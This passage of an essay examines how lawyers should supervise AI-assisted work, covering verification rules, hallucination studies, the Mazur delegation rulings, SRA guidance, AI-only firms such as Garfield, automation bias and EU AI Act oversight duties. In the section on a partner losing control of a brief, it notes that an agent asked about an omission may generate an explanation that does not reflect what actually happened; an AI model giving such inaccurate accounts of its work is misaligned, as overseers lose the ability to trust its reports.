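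But a lawyer may not know which aspects are material until it is too late. Suppose the manager's email in the contract case was among the 45,000 documents that the AI system set aside. Nobody would have flagged that decision as material at the time, because the system had wrongly treated the email as unimportant. Morris is aware of the general problem, and gives the omission of a decisive record as an example of a risk that accurate text can hide. It is probably best to judge materiality by the stage of work rather than by the individual item. Document sorting as a whole is clearly material, since the claim may depend on it, so the lawyer should test how well the system sorts.

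COPRAC's wording is also less extreme than Morris fears if "professional judgment" has its usual meaning. A lawyer can exercise judgment over a document's formatting by deciding that the formatting needs no review. On that reading, the two versions would often lead to the same result. But a lawyer facing a complaint would depend on the disciplinary authorities reading the comment that way, and Morris's version would give the lawyer something more definite to rely on.

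The second consultation closed on 6 August 2026, and no final decision seems to have been announced since. Mohebbi and Brewer explain that the changes affect only the comments, not the rules themselves. SB 574 sets a strict duty for citations in court papers and a looser one for other AI output, which is close to what Morris wanted, at least on how much lawyers must verify.

### Whether familiarity with a tool justifies less checking

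The ABA's ethics committee endorsed much of the proportionate view in *Formal Opinion 512* (2024), its first opinion on generative AI. The committee said that how much a lawyer needs to verify depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who generates ideas with a tool designed for legal work may need to check less, particularly if past experience with the tool gives them a reasonable basis for relying on it. Similarly, a lawyer who wants AI summaries of many long contracts does not necessarily have to read every contract if they have already checked the tool's summaries against a smaller set and found them accurate. The lawyer remains fully responsible in either case.

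An article in the National Law Review objects to both this advice and Mississippi's Ethics Opinion No. 267, which advises lawyers to "trust but verify" what AI produces. The article argues that trust is the wrong starting point for tools known to invent authorities and quotations, misstate rulings and present mistaken analysis with confidence.

Past experience with a tool is an especially weak reason to trust it if the lawyer has not been checking its work, because the mistakes the lawyer missed look like successes. A lawyer who never opens the cited cases will believe that the tool has a perfect record until a judge finds an error. The experience may also come from a different kind of task. A lawyer who has seen a tool summarise leases very well for a year can easily trust it to find recent decisions on late delivery, which it may do poorly.

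The contract example is stronger because the lawyer has compared the tool's work with the originals. The opinion would be safer if it gave credit only for such testing, not for familiarity. Even then, a small test proves less than it seems to. If the lawyer checks the summaries of 30 contracts and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 10%, by the rule of thumb for error-free samples (three divided by 30). If 470 contracts remain, up to 47 of their summaries could be faulty. That might be acceptable for a first look at a company's standard sales contracts, but it would be reckless if the client was about to buy the company and one bad clause could cost millions.

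A stronger defence of the ABA's position is that if experience with a tool never counted, a lawyer would have to treat one that was wrong once in ten thousand times like one that was wrong once in five. Few people treat any other source that way. Lawyers rely on established legal databases to reproduce judgments correctly, and do not compare each judgment with the court's original. Some AI tools may come to deserve similar trust for some tasks. The disagreement is then about evidence, particularly about how often the tools are wrong.

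### How often legal AI tools are wrong

The best-known figures are now mainly of historical interest. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale put more than 200 legal questions to research tools from the two largest legal publishers, which had advertised them as free or nearly free of hallucinations. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on more than 17% of the questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research did so on about a third. The study's broad definition of hallucination included answers that misstated the law or cited a real source for something it did not support. A lawyer who only confirmed that each case existed would have missed many of these errors.

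By October 2025 the comparison with human lawyers had shifted in AI's favour. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, gave about 200 American legal research questions to three specialist legal tools, ChatGPT and lawyers working without AI. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. These scores also reflect the quality of the sources and the usefulness of the answers, so they don't mean the tools made errors on a quarter of the questions. Still, the result casts doubt on the assumption that work done without AI is the safe option. Oversight should be proportionate for the associate's unaided research too.

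Vendors have replaced many of the models behind these products since both tests, and AI has improved a great deal in the past year. The tests and Charlotin's count of court cases don't measure how often a current product makes mistakes on a particular firm's work, so a firm that wants to adjust its checking to a tool's reliability will usually have to measure that reliability itself.

Testing an AI tool should include repeating the same task. The State Bar of California warns that generative AI may produce outputs that are "probabilistic, not deterministic", so the same question can get a good answer on one try and a bad one on the next. A lawyer who tries a tool once on a familiar question and gets a good answer does not yet know how often the tool will answer it well.

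Even a low error rate can be too high for a document with many parts. If 2% of a tool's citations are false or misleading, and the errors are independent, a brief with thirty citations has about a 45% chance of containing at least one bad citation. At an error rate of 0.1%, the chance is still 3%, so a firm that files 200 such briefs a year without checking them could expect about six with a bad citation. The proportionate view therefore leads to much the same instruction as the strict one for citations in court papers, and will do so until the tools become far more accurate than any published test has shown.

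### A trainee and a specialist on the same three tasks

Suppose the company in the contract case is claiming $500,000 from the supplier. Its lawyers need a chronology of the late deliveries for their own use, a letter advising the company whether to accept an offer of $300,000, and the brief. A trainee or a lawyer with ten years' experience of contract disputes might prepare any of these with AI. Both use an approved system that links its statements to documents and stops after each task. The company has its own legal department, so it is not an especially vulnerable client.

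The table below is one reasonable way to apply the SRA's factors together with those Morris proposes. Neither the SRA nor California publishes a table like it.

| Task | What raises or lowers the risk | If the trainee prepares it | If the specialist prepares it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal chronology | Little harm at first; limited judgment; easy to trace and correct | The associate checks every disputed date and a selection of other entries, and asks what might be missing | The specialist checks the disputed dates; nobody else needs to review it |
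| Advice on the offer | $300,000 at stake; a great deal of judgment; hard to reverse once the client accepts | The partner discusses the reasoning with the trainee, reads the key documents and approves the letter | The specialist verifies the facts and law and sends it; a colleague reviews it if the issue is new or unusually complex |
| Court brief | Harm to the client and the court; public; some judgment | A responsible lawyer verifies every citation, and the partner reviews the argument and signs | A responsible lawyer verifies every citation; the partner's review of the argument can be shorter |

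How much oversight the advice letter needs depends most on who is preparing it. The offer may be attractive because the manager's email makes the claim weaker than it looks, or because a trial would cost more than the extra $200,000 is worth. A trainee could confirm that every statement in the AI's draft is accurate and still not see that the recommendation is wrong. The partner therefore has to examine the reasoning, and reading a polished letter at the end may not be enough. The specialist has probably advised on many similar offers and can do more of the work unsupervised.

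Experience hardly matters when checking whether the cases cited in the brief exist. A specialist can cite a false case too, and anyone who opens the database can find out that it does not exist. Judging whether a real case supports the argument is harder, and a specialist may do it more quickly and accurately. This assumes that legal experience helps people notice errors in AI output, which seems likely but needs separate evidence.

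Small changes in the facts can change the table. If the client were a sole trader who would lose her home if the claim failed, a second lawyer would need to review the specialist's advice, because of both the client's vulnerability and the possible harm. If the firm used an agent that chose which files to search, someone would need to check the chronology for omissions even if every entry had a working link. A specialist with ten years' experience of contract disputes who had never used the system before should not automatically get the lighter checks. The SRA's factor covers experience of similar legal work, but California's guidance also requires a reasonable understanding of the AI system.

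The person with the deadline will often be the one who decides which row a document belongs in. A trainee can avoid the partner's review by describing an AI-written letter as routine. The SRA advises firms to list the kinds of document a junior must always discuss in draft, such as novel or complex advice. This reduces the risk because the trainee no longer makes the choice.

Facts can also move between documents that need different levels of checking. The associate might copy a delivery date from the internal chronology into the advice letter three weeks later. Nobody checked that date carefully, because a mistake in a working document would have wasted only fifteen minutes of a colleague's time, but now the client may rely on it when deciding whether to accept $300,000. If the date went into the brief instead, the partner would have another chance to catch the mistake when checking the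 cited evidence. For the letter, the firm has to make its own rule that anyone who reuses a fact checks it against the source.

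## The view that the firm's processes can do much of the supervising

A firm can supervise some work through its processes, for example by requiring anyone who reuses a fact to check it against the source. Once written, the rule covers every case, whether or not a partner remembers to ask. Some lawyers and regulators would supervise much of the work this way, so that no senior person needs to read every document.

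Proponents of this view rely on four controls. A workflow sets the order of the steps and who carries out each one. Limits of authority define what a worker or an AI system may do without asking. For example, they might allow sending a reminder but not accepting an offer. Escalation rules list the events that send a case to someone senior. Audits check finished work, including work that nobody has flagged.

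Suppose an English firm uses AI to write 2,000 letters a month demanding payment of unpaid invoices. If solicitors spend ten minutes reading each letter, that takes 333 hours a month, more than two full-time jobs. The firm could instead have the software send a case to a solicitor if the debtor disputes the bill, the sum is over £5,000 or the debt is nearly too old to claim. If one case in ten meets any of these conditions, solicitors can spend half an hour on each of those 200 cases and ten minutes on each of 100 others chosen at random. This takes about 117 hours a month and gives the difficult cases three times as much time as before.

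### *Mazur* and the demand for prior approval

For six months, English law seemed to forbid much of this for claims that reached court. The dispute began when two clients, Julia Mazur and Jerome Stuart, did not pay a bill of £54,263.50 from the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys. The firm hired Goldsmith Bowers, another law firm, to recover the money. Peter Middleton, whose title was Head of Commercial Litigation, did most of the work for Goldsmith Bowers. He had no current practising certificate, so he was not an authorised person. According to the High Court's *Julia Mazur & Ors v Charles Russell Speechlys LLP* (2025), he took the client's instructions, issued the claim through the court's online system, drafted and served the formal documents, and instructed a barrister.

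The Legal Services Act 2007 reserves the conduct of litigation to authorised people, and anyone else who carries it on commits a criminal offence unless they could not reasonably have known. Mazur and Stuart, who represented themselves, objected to Middleton's role. A deputy district judge halted the claim because he saw no sign that anyone else at Goldsmith Bowers was involved. Robert Ashall, a solicitor and director of the firm, then explained that he had supervised Middleton throughout. They had discussed individual cases regularly and met every month, and the SRA had made Ashall's direct supervision a condition of Middleton's employment. A second judge let the claim continue and ordered Mazur and Stuart to pay £10,653 in costs, and they appealed.

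Mr Justice Sheldon asked the SRA and the Law Society, the solicitors' professional body, for their views. Both answered that an unauthorised employee could *support* a solicitor who was conducting litigation, but could not conduct it *under a solicitor's supervision*. The SRA had taken the opposite view in a letter to Goldsmith Bowers in December 2024. Sheldon adopted the distinction on 16 September 2025, but did not decide whether Middleton's work was supporting a solicitor or conducting litigation.

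The ruling threatened firms that handle large numbers of debt recovery or injury claims, because their unauthorised staff routinely issue proceedings. It also threatened law centres, charities that give free legal help, where one solicitor may work with up to five caseworkers who run their own cases. The Chartered Institute of Legal Executives (CILEX) has about 17,500 members, most of whom are not individually authorised to conduct litigation. It had not been a party to the case or been asked for its views, but it obtained permission to appeal.

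At the appeal in February 2026, the Law Society at first argued for what Sir Colin Birss, who gave the main judgment, called "universal prior approval". An employee could prepare a claim form, but a solicitor would have to adopt it before the employee issued it. The Law Society said this applied even when the deadline for claiming was about to pass and nobody could reach the solicitor. This would in effect have required sign-off for every claim, much as American courts require it for every brief.

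The SRA then accepted that a firm with rigorous controls might issue simple debt claims that no solicitor had seen, and the Law Society adopted this exception. Miller and Nelson (2026), who represented CILEX without charge, explain in *Mazur & others v CILEX & others* that the concession helped CILEX because, if an employee can lawfully issue a claim before any solicitor knows about it, the only logical reason is that the solicitor is still responsible for it.

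### What the Court of Appeal decided

The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling on 31 March in *Julia Mazur & Ors v Chartered Institute of Legal Executives* (2026). Birss, one of the three judges, divided the Act's phrase "carry on the conduct of litigation" into two parts. The "conduct of litigation" means the tasks, such as issuing a claim. To "carry on" means to direct and control those tasks and take responsibility for them. An employee who issues a claim for a solicitor therefore performs the task, while the solicitor carries on the conduct of the litigation. The solicitor keeps formal responsibility for the step and the professional duties that come with it, including proper standards of work and the duty to the court.

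This kind of delegation requires "proper direction, management supervision and control". Birss left the details to the regulators but described how the level of supervision could vary. Some work needs a solicitor's approval in advance. For routine work, it may be enough for the solicitor to meet the employee regularly and sample their work. Brick Court Chambers' *Unpicking the Mazur muddle* (2026) concludes that staff may act in an individual case without express instructions.

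The judges later made a small correction that could matter to firms. According to the press summary of the Court of Appeal's judgment in *CILEX and others v. Mazur and others* (2026), delegation was lawful "provided" that the solicitor put appropriate arrangements in place. The revised judgment instead requires those arrangements "as a matter of regulation". A firm with poor arrangements therefore seems to risk discipline, but its paralegals do not automatically commit a crime.

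They could still commit an offence if the supervision was not real. Lady Justice Andrews agreed with Birss but added that the question will always be whether the unauthorised person "is in truth acting on behalf of the authorised individual". Local Government Lawyer (2026) interprets this as requiring genuine delegation, and advises solicitors to stay actively engaged and keep evidence of it on the file. *Mazur* itself supports that advice, since the first judge halted the claim partly because he saw no evidence of Ashall's supervision.

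The ruling removed a legal obstacle to supervision by process. It is weaker evidence that processes catch mistakes, because the judges were interpreting a criminal statute and did not compare how often errors are missed when a firm checks a sample with how often they are missed when a solicitor reads everything.

### Whether the reasoning extends to AI

*Mazur* concerned delegation to people. The court did not decide whether a solicitor may delegate the conduct of litigation to an AI system, so lawyers who apply the case to AI are arguing by analogy.

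The best argument for the analogy is Birss's distinction between doing a task and being responsible for it. A clerk without a licence can issue a claim because a solicitor directs the work and is responsible for it. If the solicitor has the same control over software that fills in the same form, the client and the court seem no less protected. The Act has also never covered purely clerical or mechanical steps, such as delivering a claim form. Some software does little more than that, although an agent that reads a defence and decides how to answer it goes well beyond clerical work.

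After the High Court ruling, Philip Young, the founder of the AI-based law firm Garfield, made a different argument in Legal Futures' *Pioneering AI law firm untroubled by impact of Mazur*. He said that his software "is not a person" under the Act and so cannot conduct litigation. He is probably right about the software, but the company that sells an AI system is a legal person. Birss explained that people who represent themselves cannot delegate the conduct of their case to an unauthorised outsider. If a company with no solicitors sold them an agent that issued and ran their claims, a court might find that the company was conducting litigation illegally. Young's firm avoids this problem because it is authorised and a solicitor oversees its work.

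There are good reasons not to apply the whole ruling to AI. Birss relied heavily on history. Solicitors had delegated work to clerks since Victorian times, courts had accepted the practice, and Parliament must have known about it when it passed the 2007 Act. AI agents have no such history. The SRA also has some direct control over who works in a law firm, and it used the Solicitors Act 1974 to set conditions on Middleton's job. It has no comparable control over AI systems, although it can act against the firms that use them.

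The light supervision that Birss described also depends partly on conversation. An experienced legal executive who meets a solicitor once a month can mention the case that has been worrying her. An AI system can list doubtful cases too, but the firm would have to test whether that list usually includes the cases that go wrong.

The principle about responsibility therefore extends to AI much more easily than the permission to check only a sample of the work. A firm can work out from *Mazur* who would answer for an AI-written claim form, but not how many such forms a solicitor should read. Before the appeal, the law firm CMS published *Artificial intelligence in litigation practice post Ayinde and Mazur*, which advises firms to define who may do what, under whose authority and with what supervision. The reversal on appeal did not weaken that advice.

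### Delegation by defined process

On 12 June 2026 the SRA replaced its supervision guidance with a version that firms can use to design such a process. Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling* reports that the document grew from nine pages to 24.

The SRA allows a solicitor to delegate work either by giving particular tasks to particular people or by developing a process with "a clear scheme of delegation". The solicitor must also be able to show that they "directed the progress of any given matter". They can do this by giving instructions on each case, or by setting a standard way of working under which staff must refer anything non-standard to the supervisor. The second option apparently allows a solicitor to direct a case without opening the file.

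The permission comes with conditions. Firms should set out standing processes clearly so that staff and supervisors can look up the limits of what the solicitor has delegated. Firms may build the process into case-management software, but should then extract and review the data it collects. They also need to carry out audits, act promptly on any problems the audits find, and record why they chose these controls. The SRA may take action if an unauthorised person in practice decides strategy, makes the substantive decisions or deals with the court as if the case were their own.

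The SRA gives the example of an invented firm that handles low-value road accident claims. One solicitor supervises three legal executives, who manage five paralegals. The solicitor writes every template and process. The legal executives make sure the paralegals follow the rules, and report any exceptions. The solicitor meets the legal executives every week and the paralegals as often as their experience requires. Only the solicitor makes decisions about the medical reports.

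The solicitor also reviews figures for the whole department, such as caseloads, average case lengths and settlements, complaints and audit scores. These can reveal some mistakes that a partner who read every letter would miss. For example, if the average settlement fell from £2,400 to £1,900 after the firm changed a template, each settlement might still look reasonable on its own.

A firm could have an AI system write the paralegals' letters and keep most of this structure. But the solicitor in the example supervises eight people, who can write only so many letters. The SRA does not explain how much the solicitor would have to sample if an AI system wrote thousands of letters a week.

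### Garfield and other firms built around AI

The SRA had already licensed a firm that offers its service entirely through AI. Its *Register of licensed bodies (ABS)* shows that Garfield.Law received its licence on 14 March 2025, with Young as head of legal practice. Garfield helps businesses recover debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court. According to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*, a client uploads an unpaid invoice, and the system checks whether the debt is too old to claim and whether the debtor is solvent. It can then write a reminder for £2 or a formal demand for £7.50. If the debtor still does not pay, the system can issue a claim, respond to a defence and prepare the papers for trial.

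The regulator spent eight months examining the firm. When it announced the approval, the SRA described several safeguards:

- Garfield takes a step only if the client has approved it.
- The system cannot propose case law, because of the risk of hallucination.
- The firm has processes to check the quality of work, protect confidential information and guard against conflicts of interest.
- It oversees claims more closely in the launch phase.
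- Named solicitors are responsible for all the system's outputs, and the firm must carry insurance.

The client's approval is useful mainly as a check on the facts. A plumber can confirm that he finished a job on 3 May and is owed £800, but probably not that the claim form describes the contract properly. Garfield's design reflects this, since Young expects the client to provide the facts and the system to provide the knowledge of procedure. The firm therefore needs another source of quality control.

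The ban on proposing case law is a better example of what a process can do. A lawyer who lets AI cite cases has to open each one, but if the system cannot propose any, that source of error largely disappears and nobody has to look for it. But Garfield can do less as a result. It also doesn't advise on the merits of a case, according to the Global Legal Post's *Legal regulator approves first AI-driven law firm*. Restrictions like these suit a claim for an unpaid invoice much better than a complicated contract dispute.

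At the launch, Young checked every document himself and planned to move to "risk-based sampling" once he was confident in the system. The prices explain why, since the £7.50 fee for a formal demand pays for only two minutes of reading at £225 an hour, the rate one English firm charges for a trainee. Young was still checking each document after the High Court ruling in *Mazur*, and told Legal Futures that he would hire more solicitors if there were too many for him to check. He also expected the hard work to be limited, because the claims that take the longest to check are the defended ones, which make up only about 2–5% of the total.

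Garfield, the best-known AI law firm in England, does not seem to have announced a move to sampling since then. It is not yet evidence that a good process can replace a solicitor who reads everything, because according to the available accounts it has had both. Young also argues that much of Garfield's work falls outside the rules on litigation, since 70–80% of formal demands lead to payment or some other resolution before a claim begins. The Court of Appeal agreed that work before litigation is unlikely to count as conducting litigation, but the SRA's general duty to supervise still covers those demands.

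A Channel 4 documentary tested Garfield against a trainee solicitor in 2025. Each prepared a claim for a builder who was owed £4,500. The trainee took four hours and cost £1,080 including tax, while Garfield took less than ten minutes and charged £120. The trainee's supervisor, who did not know which was which, preferred the trainee's documents because they contained more information. She called Garfield's "a good attempt" but thought the judge would have to ask quite a few questions. One claim is weak evidence, and AI has improved greatly since. But the test suggests that an audit should look for missing facts as well as false statements, because a claim can be accurate in every line and still lack facts that the judge needs.

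Other firms have followed, including Keith and Farringdon, two conveyancing firms that Legal Futures says have built their operations around AI from the start. *Mazur* does not settle how they must supervise, because the Act has separate provisions for property work. These allow an unauthorised person to do reserved conveyancing work only if an authorised person in the same organisation directs and supervises them. In June 2026 the SRA (2026) agreed to take part in a government-funded AI Growth Lab, which will help developers bring AI services to market under existing rules.

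### Supervising the provider, and using AI to check AI

When a firm buys an AI agent instead of building one, another company controls much of the process. The Oregon State Bar addressed this in February 2026 in Formal Opinion 2026-208, on agents that talk to prospective clients on a firm's behalf. According to *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake*, on the Washington State Bar Association's blog NWSidebar, lawyers may use these agents with conditions. They must understand how the agent reacts to particular prompts and monitor it so that it does not appear to accept someone as a client, promise services the firm can't deliver or guarantee a result.

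The opinion bases this duty on Rule 5.3, which governs help from nonlawyers, and applies the rule to the company that provides the agent rather than to the agent itself. This avoids the awkwardness of treating software as a person. It is also practical, because a company can sign a contract, explain how it tested the agent and warn the firm before changing the underlying model. If a lawyer only corrected individual conversations, the same fault could return the next day.

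The provider cannot do all the supervising, though. It may not know that the firm represents the caller's opponent, or that the firm stopped taking employment cases last month. Oregon therefore keeps lawyers responsible for the accuracy of all work product, including what a chatbot produces.

Some developers also want AI to do part of the checking. Young plans automated checks, "additional to human oversight", on the accuracy and completeness of Garfield's documents. The free legal system Lavern already runs automated checks on its drafts. Legal Futures interprets the SRA's new guidance as allowing AI tools that support supervision, as long as an authorised individual stays accountable.

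An AI checker can read every document, which would cost too much with human auditors. How much it helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the system it checks. Suppose an AI system gets 2% of letters wrong and the checker misses one error in ten. If the misses are spread evenly across all types of error, only 0.2% of letters go out with an error. But if half of the errors come from an out-of-date template that both systems treat as correct, the checker misses all of those and a tenth of the rest. Then 1.1% of letters go out with an error, and the checker has caught only 45% of the errors instead of 90%.

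This is why a checker should work from something other than the first system's sources, such as the original invoice or the court's own rules. In *Noland*, the lawyer's other AI tools failed to catch the fabricated quotations, so relying on a second tool alone is risky. Newer models would probably do better, but AI still seems most useful here for deciding which documents a person should read first. The firm can test the AI's ranking by checking some of the documents it ranked as safe.

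### When the process replaces judgment

The main objection to this view is that people can follow a process without thinking about the case in front of them. *Using AI for Legal Tasks* (2026), from EDRM, which develops standards for electronic evidence, distinguishes using AI from over-delegating to it. A tool may help with the work around a professional duty, but should not complete tasks that require human judgment. In a firm that has delegated too much, the solicitor's name is still on the file, but no person has made the decisions. The Law Gazette, discussing AI after the High Court ruling, warns that the solicitor's role could become like that of a fuse, which absorbs failure but "does not direct the flow of current".

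Two of the SRA's invented cases show how this can happen without any AI. In one, six paralegals at a conveyancing firm use a detailed template to advise buyers about leases from a particular developer. The developer changes its standard lease, but nobody updates the template. The paralegals don't know that they are supposed to read the leases too, and the partner never samples their work or investigates the first complaints. The firm gives wrong advice for more than five years and is fined £15,000. In the other case, 12 paralegals follow a process map for consumer claims, and some ignore whatever the other side tells them. Their supervisor works three days a week, has a background in criminal cases and speaks to them about casework only when they ask. That firm is fined £30,000.

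Supporters of supervision by process can answer that both firms had instructions but little supervision. The conveyancing firm had no audit and nobody responsible for keeping the template current. A partner who read every outgoing letter, but not the leases, would have approved the same mistake hundreds of times, while an auditor who compared a single letter with its lease after the change could have found it. Revell and Devin (2026) similarly tell firms and their insurers, in *SRA’s New Supervision Guidance Following Mazur*, that naming a supervisor or documenting a reporting line does not satisfy the SRA, and that even a very experienced lawyer may struggle to show adequate oversight of too many files.

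The reply works well for mistakes that repeat, but less well for occasional ones. The firm in the earlier example sends 2,000 letters a month and audits 100 of the 1,800 that no solicitor would otherwise see. If every letter contains the same error, the auditor will find it in the first letter they check properly. If one letter in a hundred is wrong, 18 faulty letters go out each month, and there is a 37% chance that the audit includes none of them. When it does include one, the letter has usually been sent already, so the audit helps the firm improve later letters but does not protect the person who received the faulty one. The firm can apologise and correct the claim if the letter concerns a £200 invoice, but for an eviction or a deportation it would need an approval point before the document was sent.

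Escalation rules have a different weakness, which is that someone has to anticipate the events that should trigger them. In the contract case, the firm could tell its AI system to send the partner any email in which the client's staff discuss changing a delivery date. That rule would probably catch the manager's damaging email, but a lawyer would write the rule only after realising that the company might have agreed to the delays. A debt-recovery firm can learn its rules from thousands of similar claims, but a litigator with one unusual case has to work out what could go wrong while the case is under way, and will need to read more of the documents to do so.

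## The view that a human reviewer may have no real control

Reading more documents protects a client only if the reader can recognise a mistake and stop it going out. Sceptics about human oversight doubt that people who review AI-assisted work can reliably do either. They accept that a lawyer will sign the document and may well read it, but they think the AI system will often have determined the result by then.

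### How a partner could lose control of a brief

Suppose the partner in the contract case used to review two briefs a week and spent four hours on each. After the firm buys an AI agent, the associates start producing eight briefs a week, but the partner still has only eight hours to review them. That leaves one hour per brief, although verifying thirty citations takes five hours. Ben Green, a University of Michigan researcher who studies how governments use algorithms, has seen similar pressure in public agencies. Hindi (2025), in *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*, quotes him as saying that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

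The partner also can't easily find out how the agent produced the brief. If an associate left out an important case, the partner could ask her why, and her answer might show that she had misunderstood the claim. An agent may have run two hundred searches and dropped the case after the ninth search. If the partner asks why, the agent will generate an explanation at that point, but it may not describe what led to the omission.

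After a few months of good briefs, the partner begins to trust the agent, and an hour of review seems like enough. The partner spends that hour improving the wording of the introduction. When a brief later turns out to be flawed, the court asks who signed it.

No single step here is unreasonable. The partner has not ignored a warning or broken a firm policy, and the files would show that a senior lawyer reviewed every brief.

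### Automation bias

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green describes two kinds of mistake that result from automation bias, which is accepting a machine's output despite evidence against it. People make errors of commission when they follow a machine's bad advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem because the machine did not point it out. In the contract case, the partner would make an error of commission by approving a summary that says the supplier delivered late, after reading an email in which the company agreed to new dates. If the AI system flagged six damaging emails and the partner missed a seventh by not looking for more, that would be an error of omission.

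The bias has several likely causes. One is that people find it hard to keep looking for rare errors. If an AI system gets one document in 200 wrong and a lawyer reviews ten a day, the lawyer will see an error about once a month. Every other check finds nothing wrong, so checking starts to seem like a waste of time. A more accurate system makes this worse by giving the reviewer even less practice at finding mistakes, although the client still benefits from fewer errors.

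Another cause is the effort of rejecting a draft. A reviewer can accept a finished paragraph in seconds, but rejecting it means working out what it should have said. A reviewer who is tired or behind schedule therefore has a reason to find the paragraph acceptable.

People may also count the same evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models this mistake, known as correlation neglect, in which people treat an AI recommendation as independent of what they already know even though both rest on shared evidence. Suppose the associate and an AI system read the same ten emails and both conclude that the supplier was at fault. The associate may feel twice as sure after seeing the AI system's conclusion, even though neither has read any other emails.

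### Taking the blame

Akber Datoo, who co-chairs the Law Society's technology and law committee and runs a legal technology company, compared a lawyer to an electrical fuse. A firm can divide legal work among paralegals, outside providers and AI systems, but the law still holds one named person responsible. Datoo thinks a lawyer who does not understand how a system produces its output, or who lacks the time or authority to challenge it, is not really exercising professional judgment. If the system chooses the next procedural step, writes the document and triggers the filing, the lawyer may be "merely absorbing responsibility for a process driven elsewhere".

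Datoo supports the use of AI and wants firms to organise it better. Clients often insist that a named professional answer for the work. Datoo sees this as a deliberate allocation of liability, and he thinks clients should recognise when they are asking someone to take the blame for errors that person had no real power to prevent.

A similar idea appeared earlier in research on accidents. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) examined several well-known failures of complex automated systems and their press coverage. Elish argues that people may wrongly hold a human responsible when that person had little control over what the system did. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. Memex's *Moral crumple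 zones*, a blog post based on an Observer column, gives as examples the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France plane and the safety driver in an Uber test car.

Flying a modern aircraft is perhaps the closest comparison to signing a brief. According to Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016), software controls the aircraft for most of its flight, but American regulations make the pilots legally responsible throughout.

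Partners in a law firm have more control over how they work than these operators do. A pilot cannot decline to use the flight management system halfway across the Atlantic, but a partner can refuse to sign a brief, ask the judge for more time or stop using the agent. Partners also decide how many briefs the firm takes on. The comparison fits an associate better, since someone else may have chosen both the tool and the deadline.

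Most of the fabricated-citation cases are therefore weak evidence for the sceptics. The lawyers in *Mata* had control, since they could have looked up the decisions in a few minutes, but they failed to use it. The sceptical argument is much stronger for the manager's overlooked email, which the partner could not have found by reading the brief more carefully.

Green directs his criticism at lawmakers. He surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of algorithms used by governments and found two flaws. The policies assume that people can oversee the algorithms, but the research he reviewed suggests that they often cannot. The policies also make it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty algorithm, because officials can point to the human reviewer when someone objects. Green proposes requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that their form of oversight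 works.

Governments use these algorithms to make decisions about people who usually cannot go elsewhere, whereas a company can choose another law firm. Much of Green's evidence also comes from older and simpler systems than firms now use. But his second point applies to a firm whose partners approve an unreliable tool because "a lawyer always reviews the output". The review then makes the client less safe, since the firm might not have bought the tool without it.

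### What real oversight requires, and what EU law asks for

The sceptics' argument suggests that, to have control, a reviewer needs enough time and must know the subject and the system's weaknesses. They must also be able to reject the work and to check it against something other than the AI's own account.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, addresses human oversight in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). According to a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild (2025), people who oversee automated decisions need relevant expertise, all the information needed to evaluate a decision, and the power to override it "without fear of repercussions". That last condition is easy to overlook. An associate may have formal permission to reject an AI draft, but she will hesitate to do so if rewriting it takes six hours and the firm has quoted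 the client a price for one.

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) turns some of these conditions into legal duties for "high-risk" systems. Article 14 mostly concerns the company that develops a system (the provider), which must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Article 26 concerns the organisation that uses the system (the deployer), which, according to *Judges-in-the-loop?* (2026), must ensure that the people overseeing it have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

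| Condition | For the partner in the contract case | In the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Understands contract law and knows which tasks the system does badly | Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits and stay aware of automation bias (Article 14), and must have competence and training (Article 26) |
| Time | Has enough hours to read the documents that matter | Neither article mentions time, though "support" in Article 26 may include it |
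| Authority to refuse | Can reject the draft without being punished for the delay | Overseers must be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system (Article 14), and must have authority (Article 26) |
| A way to check | Can open the contract, the emails and the judgments | Overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly (Article 14), but neither article requires a source independent of the system |

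The Act is therefore weakest on ensuring that reviewers have enough time, which is where the partner's trouble began. An organisation could train its reviewers well, give them a stop button and still send them four times as many cases as they can read. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, similarly argues that EU law does not adequately address the quality of human oversight.

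These two articles also cover very little of what lawyers do. In the administration of justice, the Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes AI that helps a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to particular facts, and similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. Purely administrative help, such as removing names from judgments, is excluded, as are some narrow or preparatory tasks. A law firm's use of AI to draft a brief for its client is normally outside the list, but a system that a court in the EU used to analyse that brief could be on it. A firm might also have to comply for reasons unrelated to its legal work, for example if it used AI to rank applicants for trainee positions.

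The duties for Annex III systems do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. The amending law, which the law firm Cooley identifies as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026.

### When the AI is more accurate than its reviewer

A reviewer might meet all four conditions and still be worse at the task than the AI system. Medicine now has examples. On 22 October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic AI system. It simulates a panel of clinical experts who decide what to ask, choose tests and revise the diagnosis as results come in, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026).

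The researchers tested the system on 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of them. Physicians reached it in 36% with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

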